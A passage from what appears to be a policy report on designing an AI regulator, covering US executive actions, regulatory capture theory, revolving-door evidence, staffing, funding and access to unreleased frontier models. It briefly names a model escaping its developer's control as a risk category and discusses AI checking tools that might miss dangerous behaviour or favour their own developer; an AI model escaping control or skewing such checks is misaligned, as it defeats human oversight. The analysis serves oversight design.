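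Anthropic says the order did not detail the security concern behind it. Within days, a large group of cybersecurity experts objected that it had damaged their work without a compelling reason. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government has good grounds to worry about tools that make cyberattacks easier, but criticises the order as opaque, lacking published standards, and apparently confined to one company even though direct competitors may have posed similar risks. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over contract terms. The public could not tell whether the order was a prompt response to a real danger or a way of punishing a company that had annoyed the administration.

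An independent AI commission would not have prevented this. Lutnick relied on export controls, and the Commerce Department would have kept those regardless of what powers Congress gave a new regulator. Export-control law also exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules on public notice and court review, so a separate AI statute requiring officials to give reasons would not have covered the order either. Congress would have to amend the export-control law. It could let the government suspend a model immediately, but make the suspension expire after, say, 30 days unless officials gave their evidence for it to a court or to members of Congress with security clearance.

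An administration that can single out one AI developer for harsh treatment can use the same discretion to spare another. The public would find this even harder to notice, because the government would not have issued an order.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces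 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

Coordination is a sensible aim when several departments can each act against the same developer. But a president can also use a body of this kind to move decisions away from the offices Congress designed. When senators questioned Clayton in July about running the intelligence agencies, the task force did not yet exist, and the Senate gets no separate vote on his AI work. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman now sits on a body that answers to the president, who since *Slaughter* can dismiss him from the commission at any time. If the White House settles AI policy in such a group, rules about who may lead a regulator will matter less than whether the regulator has to justify its decisions in public.

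### A regulator inside the European Commission

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, much as the UK's testing institute is part of a government ministry. The Office has little independence of its own, but the Commission has a good deal. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to supervise general-purpose models, and the Commission acts through the Office, so commissioners can direct the Office's work. But the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. No elected politician can replace the people in charge over a disagreement, as a US president can.

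This arrangement protects better against pressure from national governments than against pressure from within the Commission. The Commission also promotes the European AI industry, proposes changes to the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States. Even without outside pressure, it could treat an American developer leniently to help secure a trade deal. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce other parts of the law to act independently and impartially, but it does not separate the AI Office from the rest of the Commission in the same way.

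Like CAISSI, the Office began without its own statute. The Commission created it by a decision in January 2024. The AI Act then gave the Commission duties and powers over general-purpose models that only new EU legislation can take away. The Commission could rename the Office or move its staff, but it would still have to supervise those models. A US statute could likewise give CAISSI a legal duty to test models and report the results. The president could still repeatedly dismiss its directors, but each new one would inherit that duty.

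## How regulated firms win over their regulator

Unlike a president, a developer can't dismiss an official who refuses to drop a test, so it has to give officials a reason to drop the test or keep them from learning that they need it. If this shifts regulation in the industry's favour over the long term, it is called capture.

### Routes to capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He built on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which holds that members of a small group have more reason to organise because each has more at stake. Suppose a weak testing rule saves four developers $1 billion in total and costs 300 million people $5 each. The public loses $1.5 billion, more than the developers gain. But each developer gains $250 million and will pay lobbyists to get it, while hardly anyone will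 write to Congress over $5.

In Sam Peltzman's 1976 version, officials balance competing interests, so business doesn't always win. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, connect this broader view with the rise of powerful consumer groups. They also describe how industry can put pressure on an agency through elected politicians, who need campaign money and the votes of a company's employees, shareholders and neighbours.

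Regulated firms can appeal to officials' own interests with the prospect of a job after they leave office. Laffont and Tirole consider such jobs a far more common inducement than bribes. Any harm occurs while the official is still in office, when the hope of a job at an AI developer leads them not to press an awkward question.

A firm can influence even an official who wants nothing from the industry if it controls the information that official relies on. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the argument that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and so turn to the industry's own experts for guidance. A developer that chooses which version of a model the testers see can influence their conclusion even if the testers are impartial.

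Officials may also come to share the industry's views. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture in Carpenter and Moss's book on capture. Many AI testers trained alongside people who now work for developers, and they respect the same researchers. An official in this position may approve a weak test because they sincerely believe it is good enough, and rules against corruption will not prevent this.

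### What it would take to outbid a developer

Laffont and Tirole model how a firm might buy an agency's silence. Congress can't observe a firm's technology, but the agency sometimes discovers it. The agency can then report what it found or pretend to have found nothing. The firm in their model is a monopoly hiding low costs, but the same logic applies to a developer hiding an AI system's dangerous ability.

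Suppose concealment is worth *D* to the firm. Favours lose value on the way, because a bribe risks prosecution and an official would rather have cash than dinners. Giving the official $1 of value therefore costs the firm $(1 + *c*). If the official gains *G* by reporting, the firm has to offer favours worth at least *G*, at a cost of (1 + *c*)*G*. Bribery stops being worthwhile when that cost reaches *D*, so honest reporting requires

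*G* ≥ *D*/(1 + *c*)

In this invented example, a bad test result would delay a model's release and cost its developer $500 million.

| Cost to the developer of giving an official $1 of value | Gain the official needs from reporting |
|---|---|
| $2 | $250 million |
| $10 | $50 million |
| $100 | $5 million |
| $1,000 | $500,000 |

Even if a firm must spend $100 on favours to give an official $1 of value, the official would still need a reward of $5 million, which is 25 years' pay at a salary of $200,000. No legislature will offer that, and if one did, officials would have a strong reason to exaggerate danger. The model avoids this problem by assuming that an agency can hide evidence but can't invent it, but the results of AI tests are often open to interpretation.

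A job can cost the developer even less. If the developer pays a former tester $1 million a year and gets $1 million worth of work, the favour has cost it nothing. This breaks the model's assumption that favours waste money, and no finite reward is sure to be enough. However, a tester that good could probably get a similar offer from a rival, so has less reason to please any one company.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should reduce what firms stand to gain from concealment. In their model, Congress does this by accepting a less efficient scheme that leaves the firm less profit to protect. For AI, the law could allow a limited release while the developer fixes a moderate problem. Suppose a bad result then cost the developer $20 million instead of $500 million, and favours still cost it $100 for every $1 they were worth to the official. The official would need to gain $200,000 rather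 than $5 million to make reporting the result worthwhile. But a regulator also needs the power to block the most dangerous models, and those cases will always involve large sums.

Having several independent evaluators helps most in such cases. Suppose five evaluators have each found the dangerous ability, and the developer must silence them all. It can now offer each only $1 million of value before the favours cost more than the delay. If each evaluator has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one speaks up is 97 per cent. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows more formally that dividing tasks among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture.

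The protection is weaker if all five hope for the same job, because one vacancy can influence them all. It fails if they all depend on the developer for the same incomplete access to the model.

Another way to divide the work is to have different bodies monitor firms before and after an accident. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, find that this makes an investigation more likely and helps prevent capture. An agency that approved a model has a reason to hide its mistake if the model later causes harm, so a separate body should investigate.

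Strengthening the industry's opponents is not a reliable safeguard against industry influence. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an environmental group can also gain from the agency's silence, because a poorly informed Congress allows less production and therefore less pollution. The firm and the group then both push the agency to stay silent, and a stronger environmental group can even leave the firm with more profit. Similarly, a group that wants to delay every AI model might prefer that a regulator withhold a reassuring result. The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that Congress can't shut the firm down, so it may not hold for a regulator that can block models. Opponents are more clearly useful when they bring new information. In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole consider a regulator that may side with industry, but whose proposal watchdog groups can challenge at a hearing.

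### Whether officials favour future employers

The best evidence on the jobs officials take after leaving an agency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to their later employers. Most of these employers were law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent lawyer could start at up to $160,000.

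Patent examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them, against an average grant rate of 63 per cent. The lower estimate compares each examiner's decisions on different firms and allows for some firms having better applications than others. Applications reach examiners more or less at random within each technical field, so the examiners probably weren't just picking easy cases.

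Patent examiners granted more patents to their future employers and to other firms in the same postal district, where they might have hoped to work. The grants to those other firms suggest that examiners were not simply favouring an employer they admired. Examiners who later left for private practice also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

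Financial regulators seem to behave differently. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture. They also cite a study by Ed deHaan and colleagues of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Law firms that defended companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors, so a lawyer who wanted such a job had a reason to be tough. However, the study did not show that lawyers were tougher on the companies their future employers defended.

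The prospect of a job in industry may make officials stricter or more lenient, depending on what the employer wants. A prosecutor who wins hard cases shows skill that a defence firm can sell to clients. A patent examiner who rejects a firm's applications also shows skill, but loses that firm business. In AI oversight, testers have a career reason to search hard, because developers want to hire people who can find flaws that others miss. But officials who decide whether a flaw should delay a release have more to gain from leniency. Career rules should therefore be stricter for these officials than for people who only run tests.

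### When an agency counts as captured

The patent study makes a good case that career hopes distort decisions, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's full standard for capture. That standard requires showing that policy moved away from a stated public interest, that the industry intended the shift, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused at least part of it. In the patent case, the firms may have done nothing except advertise well-paid jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't imply any explicit agreement, since a tacit understanding or social norm would produce the same pattern.

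Suppose a statute requires thorough testing, but an AI regulator cuts its test of models' cyberattack abilities from ten days to two. If the shorter test misses abilities that the longer one caught, the regulator has shifted away from the public interest. An accusation of capture would be justified if developers had privately pressed for the cut and offered the regulator early access to models in return. It would not be justified if the regulator cut the test because half its testers had resigned and nobody could run the longer version, even though the developers gained just as much.

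Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good but less than it should. The right remedy depends on which kind it is. A regulator that catches only six out of ten dangerous models because developers talked it out of better tests may be captured, but abolishing it would let those six through as well.

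### Would an AI regulator serve incumbents from the start?

Dickinson thinks that new laws for particular technologies tend to protect established companies. By Olson's logic, firms like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as liability for causing harm, which courts apply to everyone and adapt case by case.

Expensive testing rules can favour established developers over newcomers. Suppose, for illustration, that every new model needed $20 million of tests. That would add 1 per cent to the costs of a developer spending $2 billion on a model, but 40 per cent to those of a newcomer spending $50 million. The established developer might even welcome the rule. If incumbents had shaped the agency's mandate to include such rules, the agency could follow it faithfully and still serve their interests.

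Capture can also weaken rules. Carpenter calls this corrosive capture. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned the industry's agenda-setting, 13 its advocacy, 10 its influence over academic research and 9 its management of information. These opinions predate the current bills and don't measure how much influence developers had.

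California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, fits neither account neatly. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law requires little change from the companies that support it, but it stops them from quietly abandoning those practices. SB 53 also exempts smaller companies, so it does little to keep newcomers out.

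Such exemptions address much of Dickinson's worry about small rivals, but not the worry that large developers will write lenient rules for themselves. His own remedy relies on courts, which are harder for a developer to capture than an agency, but lawsuits usually come too late to prevent harm.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework calling for binding regulation of AI. Quartz reported that the company wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals. Anthropic had business reasons to take part in the debate. It was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

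In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

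*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. A court deciding whether to block a model would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators, but it would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

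Under the bill, developers could pay their evaluators, who would need no licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override many state laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules. The mandate would therefore start to go out of date as soon as the bill passed.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" and said they represented the framework the company had promoted openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and the company would revise it. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some congressional offices had asked for legislative text and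 the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Amodei had not read the draft but said the company's position on regulation was unchanged.

Hashim also says the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. He thinks its weaknesses come from Anthropic trying to protect itself from a capricious government. Anthropic has reason to fear this, because in June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models without publishing its reasons. Making the government prove its case to a court is a reasonable response, but the draft's test favours the developer too much. A short suspension, like the one suggested earlier for export controls, would also guard against arbitrary orders, and it would keep a dangerous model out of use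 during the case. The court should weigh the harm on both sides.

If Amodei's account is right, the draft shows how dependence on industry knowledge can begin before an agency exists, because congressional staff who needed text on a technical subject got it from a company the law would regulate. The draft is not evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since it has not changed any law or agency decision. Congress can reduce its dependence on industry by having its own specialists draft the technical provisions and by publishing any text that companies supply.

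### Rules for officials

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they take certain jobs or contact their old agency. US law permanently bars former officials from representing others before the government on specific matters they handled personally, and senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Even with these limits, former SEC staff filed 789 notices over five years saying they would represent outside companies before the agency, some within days of leaving, according to a count cited by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

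A stricter rule could ban officials from working for any frontier developer for a year. This would make a job offer less valuable as a favour, but it would also make the government job less attractive. A tester who could move from $200,000 to $1 million would lose up to $800,000 by waiting, and might never join the regulator. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their findings do not by themselves justify such restrictions, which can put off talented people. They add that the prospect of a better job may make officials work harder, even if it also biases them. The best compromise is probably a ban of six to twelve months, on full government pay, for officials who decided cases about the developer that wants to hire them. Testers with no say in decisions could leave without waiting.

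Bans on owning shares in developers have a better balance of benefits and drawbacks. If approving a developer's model would raise its share price by 5 per cent, an official who owns $2 million of the shares would gain $100,000 by approving it. Selling the shares removes that incentive without limiting the official's career. US law already forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own financial interests, but a regulator with only a few developers to oversee can't work well if its staff must keep stepping aside. An AI statute should therefore require officials to sell these shares. Recruits from developers may hold shares that they can't sell at once, so they would need a deadline and should stay out of cases about their former employer until they sell. The ban should exempt broad investment funds, such as those in an official's pension, since one decision will hardly change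 their value.

Meeting logs do little about an official's private hope of a job, but they make other kinds of influence easier to trace. The patent office does not require examiners to record their interviews with applicants, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could not tell how often they met. If a log showed three private meetings with a developer just before a test was shortened, that would not prove capture, but investigators would know where to look. The log would also provide part of the evidence of industry action that Carpenter and Moss demand. It is useful only if it also records what the developer asked for.

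Rotation moves officials to a different developer before they grow too close to their current one. If a tester needs three months to learn a company's systems, moving every year uses up a quarter of the tester's time, and moving every two years uses up an eighth. The patent evidence suggests that rotation won't remove career bias, because examiners favoured firms that might have hired them, not just those that did. A tester who would work for any of five developers has a reason to go easy on all five. Rotation is more useful against friendship and habit, particularly if the old and new testers work on one case together and the newcomer can question established shortcuts.

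Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes to rotate people in the other direction, from developers into expert groups that respond to reports of danger. The groups would be independent of the developers whose reports they receive, and would also include government evaluators and outside experts. Staff on loan would have to step aside from cases where they have a conflict of interest. The rotation would give the government up-to-date expertise that it could not easily hire, but an engineer from one developer might treat another developer leniently in the hope of similar treatment later, or harshly because the two compete. Staff on loan should therefore explain the evidence and leave the decision to others.

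## Keeping expert staff, money and access to models

Rules about officials' jobs and shares achieve little if nobody at the regulator can recognise a dangerous model. Somebody has to spend months learning how to test a developer's systems, and an official on a fixed salary may see little reason to make the effort. The delegation models in earlier sections mostly assume that an agency already knows more than the legislature.

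### Why officials learn

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models when an official will make the effort to gain expertise. Its "zealots" care about policy, while its "slackers" care only about material rewards. Private employers pay more than the government does, and much of what an official learns, such as an agency's procedures and records, is of little use elsewhere. Learning it is therefore worthwhile only for someone who expects to stay and to have some influence.

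The model has two periods. Learning costs the official *c*, and using the knowledge in the first period is worth *v*₁. The official then keeps the job with probability *p*. Making the decisions in the second period, instead of leaving them to a successor, is worth *v*₂, but staying means giving up extra pay of *g*. An official who would want to stay learns if

*v*₁ + *p*(*v*₂ − *g*) > *c*

Slackers get nothing from influencing policy, so they never learn, and they leave for better pay.

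Suppose learning costs an AI tester the equivalent of $100,000 in effort. Using the knowledge is worth $40,000 to the tester in the first period and $300,000 in the second, when Congress trusts proven experts with bigger decisions. Staying for the second period costs the tester $200,000 in lost pay. The expected benefit of learning, after subtracting lost pay, is $130,000 if the tester has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the job, so the tester learns, but only $90,000 if the chance is 50 per cent, so the tester doesn't. Job security isn't enough by itself, because if Congress narrows the agency's discretion so that using the knowledge is worth only $250,000 in the second period, the expected benefit falls to $85,000 even with a 90 per cent chance of staying, and the tester doesn't learn.

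Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have "politicized competence" or no competence at all. If it controls officials tightly, it gets uninformed clerks who carry out a fixed policy. It can get experts by offering secure jobs and real discretion, but those experts will have strong views and pull policy in their own direction. As in Bawn's model, a legislature that wants better information has to accept some bureaucratic drift. Clerks are good enough when a policy involves little uncertainty, which is not true of frontier AI.

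The model fits AI testers imperfectly, because many of their skills are valuable to developers too. *Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) extends it to agencies whose staff have such skills. In the extended model, slackers also have a reason to train, since training leads to a better job elsewhere. The agency then has to keep the zealots once they are trained, which it does by raising pay steeply on promotion.

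Cameron and colleagues illustrate this with two bureaus of the US Treasury. In 2011, 8.7 per cent of staff at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines banks, left government service, compared with 4.6 per cent at the office that manages the public debt. Many bank examiners left in their first ten years, around the time they took a demanding exam that showed private employers what they could do. Among staff with 20 to 25 years' service, 38 per cent at the Comptroller's office earned more than $150,000, compared with 8 per cent at the debt office. A comparison of two bureaus can't prove the theory, but an AI regulator should expect to train people who then leave, and should save its largest pay rises for experienced testers it wants to keep.

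In the model of Cameron and colleagues, political interference reduces both how much officials learn and how hard they work on policy. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* concerned the commissioners who run an agency, so Congress can probably still protect the ordinary staff who test models from dismissal. That protection might matter more for expertise than a fixed term for the agency's head.

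### A reputation to protect

Experts with strong views may still hold back if they care what other experts think of them. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes the FDA's reputation as the primary source of its power and also one of its ultimate constraints. In an interview with the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive (*Science and Politics at the FDA*, 2010), Carpenter argued that reputation explains the agency's history better than capture or a hunger for power does. It is hard to explain why drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the FDA's new powers if industry controlled it, or why the agency was flexible about drugs for HIV and cancer if it simply wanted to obstruct.

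Concern for their reputation can restrain officials without any action by Congress. A drug reviewer risks the contempt of doctors and scientists by approving a drug on weak evidence or rejecting a good one without sound reasons.

Concern for reputation can also make officials defend their mistakes. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, noted that the FDA office that approved new drugs also had legal authority over them once they were on sale, although it had the least reason to question its own approvals. Carpenter conceded that this effect is difficult to prove. The FDA also lacked suitable penalties at the time. By September 2004, companies had promised 1,191 follow-up studies and had not started 68 per cent of them. The FDA couldn't fine them for this, and suspending a drug's approval would have hurt patients. An AI regulator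 needs small penalties as well as the power to withdraw a model. The FDA's experience also strengthens the case for a separate body to investigate approved models.

Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) warn in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* that politicians hesitate to challenge an agency that influential groups admire, and that outsiders struggle to tell real expertise from an agency's claims about itself. A respected AI regulator could therefore drift further from its mandate than an obscure one before Congress objected. Congress can reduce this risk by having its own specialists repeat some of the regulator's tests.

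Because the US testing centre, CAISI, has stopped publishing its research, outside scientists cannot judge its work, and its testers have less professional reputation at stake. Publishing its methods and error rates, while keeping dangerous details secret, would restore some of the testers' incentive to do good work.

An agency's reputation also depends on the people who earned it. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that many talented staff left the FDA under President George W. Bush and that the damage would take a long time to repair. More recently, a former employee of the FDA's drug centre wrote in Asterisk that more former colleagues had left within several months than they could count.

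### What $10 million buys

CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, compared with roughly $80 million for its UK counterpart, according to ABC News. If each tester costs $300,000 a year, including pension and office, CAISSI's budget would pay for 33 testers and the UK budget for about 267, if nothing were spent on computing.

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000. Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay. That year Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at over $300,000, not counting shares, and the most sought-after researchers earn several times as much. If CAISSI had to spend $1.2 million a year per tester to compete for those researchers, its whole budget would pay for only eight testers.

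Congress may provide more. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for the centre, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law. Khan thinks the main constraint with that budget would be the cost of scarce experts and of secure computers for classified work. Computing power would matter less, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one.

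OpenAI suggests copying the special hiring rules the government used for its semiconductor programme. Khan replies that such rules speed up hiring but do not close the pay gap. A government can offer things that developers can't, such as access to classified intelligence and a say in public decisions. By Gailmard and Patty's logic, these attract people who care about policy. A regulator should therefore use its money to narrow the pay gap for such people, without trying to match developers' pay.

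Shortages do the most damage when a developer may release its model if the testers miss a deadline. OpenAI proposes such a rule, even for delays caused by a lack of staff or equipment. Khan observes that oversight would then be weakest when the testers were most overloaded. The rule would also let a later Congress weaken the testing requirement by cutting the budget, without amending the law. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead, or funding that rises with the number of tests.

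### Who should pay

Congress funds most US agencies through appropriations that it votes on each year. This gives legislators regular control, but it lets a new majority severely underfund an agency without changing its mandate. It also discourages recruits, since few people will take a large pay cut for a job that might lose its funding the next year.

Congress could instead provide five years of funding at once. Later legislators would need to pass a new law to take it back. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has stronger formal protection because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve without annual votes. But in 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau may draw. Protected funding makes cuts more visible and harder to pass, but it can't prevent them.

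Regulators can also get money from the firms they regulate. Some charge a user fee for a service, such as reviewing an application, while others charge a levy on every firm in an industry. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its money from charges to banks and sets its own pay scales, which helps it pay experienced examiners more than most agencies can.

The FDA's drug fees, the best-known American case, have in recent years covered well over half the cost of reviewing new drugs. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the fee programme with largely eliminating the US lag behind other countries in approving medicines. Under the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), applications provide 20 per cent of the fee revenue and annual charges the other 80. The agency keeps the application fee whether or not it approves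 the drug, so approving a bad drug brings it no extra revenue.

Drug companies have more influence every five years, when the programme comes up for renewal. The current law expires in September 2027, and without renewal the FDA would lose its authority to collect the fees. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the FDA and the industry negotiate a package of fees and performance goals, including faster reviews, which then goes to Congress. An agency that depends on the money has a strong reason to reach agreement before the law expires.

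The latest talks with industry took 127 negotiating sessions, Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026*. Patients and consumers had a much smaller part. In April 2026 officials outlined the proposed agreement to consumer groups in a two-hour meeting, where the groups raised concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). The next month's meeting, the seventh in the series, lasted half an hour and was held to confirm that the talks with industry had ended, according to FDA (2026) records. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reported that the draft was published in August, after which the public could comment on it.

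Many of the 127 sessions probably dealt with technical details that mattered only to companies, so the number of sessions doesn't measure influence. But the talks also covered public policy. The FDA had proposed charging companies an extra $10 million if they first tested a drug on people outside the US. By April, the industry appeared to have replaced this with a $2 million discount for testing in the US, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

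The draft agreement contains one useful idea for AI. As Arnold & Porter describes it, the agreement would let the FDA extend the target date for a review once, which would give reviewers with an unanswered safety question an alternative to a rushed approval.

A regulator can have plenty of money and still lose expert staff, as the FDA has even though it collects fees. Gingery (2026) reported in *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending* that the fee programme's payroll costs rose between the 2024 and 2025 financial years despite layoffs and voluntary departures.

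Carpenter favours keeping the revenue but calling it a tax and ending the contractual link between the payments and the agency's performance. This would suit AI even better than drugs, because an AI regulator would depend on so few companies. If five developers funded a $100 million budget equally, losing one would cut it by $20 million. Congress should set the levy by a formula in the statute, such as a share of each company's spending on training, and have the Treasury cover any shortfall. Congress should also set the performance goals itself, after hearing from developers and their critics, so that the regulator doesn't have to negotiate the levy or the goals with the companies it tests.

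Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would go further and exclude industry money from any work on defining what counts as safe, using it for shared testing equipment instead. This separation is important when contributions are voluntary, but matters less under a compulsory levy because a developer that dislikes a standard still has to pay.

### Getting access to unreleased models

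Money and staff are no use if developers decide what the staff can see. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Testers who embarrass a company may therefore get less time with its next model, or none. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreements that tie several years of funding to several years of access, including access to models that companies use only internally, so that no one can quietly withdraw either.

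A legal duty to give access would be stronger than an agreement. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the UK set up its institute in 2023 to monitor risks but did not regulate the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 had promised to fill this gap but had not yet done so when they wrote. Britain's institute has far more money than CAISSI, but without such a law it still depends on developers' consent.

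A right of access needs to be specific. If testers can use only the finished product, its safeguards may hide an ability that someone who stole the model could unlock by removing them. The statute should therefore cover versions without safeguards, models in internal use and the developer's own test results, and guarantee enough time to examine them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that access to every developer's unreleased models would make the regulator a prime target for spies. To reduce that risk, testers should work on the developer's secure systems where possible and avoid taking copies.

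Secondments bring in knowledge that isn't written down. Khan points out that a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers, since hardly anyone else has the expertise. Engineers on loan can explain this year's training methods, but they have little reason to master the regulator's procedures and past cases if they will leave in a year, so permanent staff need to know these. To recruit permanent staff, Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships that commit students to years of government service, like those intelligence agencies already use.

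### Inspectors who work at the company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full time at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its rules require plant operators to give these resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Operators must also ensure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival. An inspector can normally spend no more than seven years at one plant, which limits how close they grow to its staff.

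Resident inspectors, who live near a plant and work there every day, can still miss a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years, even though the plant had resident inspectors. Resident inspectors therefore need visiting specialists to look at the same evidence afresh.

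The SAFE AI Act, a 2026 US draft bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn that a safety team had objected to a launch, or that a model was already doing important internal work months before its planned release. They would learn little of this just by being in the office, so they would need to read records of training runs, internal use and safety tests as the company created them, and to speak to staff without a manager present.

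Two residents at each of five developers would cost about $3 million a year at $300,000 each. That is 3% of the budget of a regulator with $100 million, but almost a third of CAISSI's present budget. Seven years may be too long for residents to stay, since friendships and hopes of a job could develop much sooner. If each served four years and the regulator replaced one of the two every two years, a newcomer would always overlap with someone who knew the company. Like staff on loan, residents should leave decisions about releases to others.

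### Using AI to regulate AI

A small staff can do more if AI systems help read test records, check a developer's report for inconsistencies or design new tests. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that regulators will have to use such tools to keep up, and borrows rules for using them from administrative law. Legislatures and courts already supervise agencies that know more than they do by limiting the agencies' tasks, requiring reasons for decisions and reviewing how they were made. Similarly, an AI system could propose the threshold at which a model needs full testing if it had clear instructions, explained its proposal and left the final choice to an accountable person.

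AI systems don't have to be rewarded with secure jobs or influence over policy for learning, so using them might avoid Gailmard and Patty's dilemma. However, a regulator's best tools may come from the companies it regulates. A developer could withdraw a tool, raise its price or learn which weaknesses the regulator was investigating from the questions it asked. A tool might also rate its own developer's models too favourably, even if nobody intended it to.

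Suppose 50 of a regulator's records of a model's behaviour show something dangerous, and an AI system finds 40 of them. A second system that also misses a fifth of dangerous records, independently of the first, would on average leave only 2 undiscovered. If both systems tend to miss the same kinds of records, all 10 could remain undiscovered. Buying the second system from a different developer helps, but developers use similar data and methods, so the two systems may still make some of the same mistakes.

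The regulator can measure this by secretly adding records that its own experts know to be dangerous and counting how many each system misses. It should also have people check a random sample of the records that no system flagged. For sensitive work, it could run an openly available model on its own computers. This would keep its questions private and prevent a supplier from cutting off its access, though the model might be less capable.

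These checks still require human experts, and heavy use of AI could reduce their number. A tester who only approves an AI system's conclusions has less reason to learn how to reach them. Regulators should therefore have staff carry out some complete tests themselves and compare the results with the system's. This takes longer, but it helps staff recognise when the system is wrong and lets them continue testing if its developer withdraws it.

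## Handing the checking to private bodies

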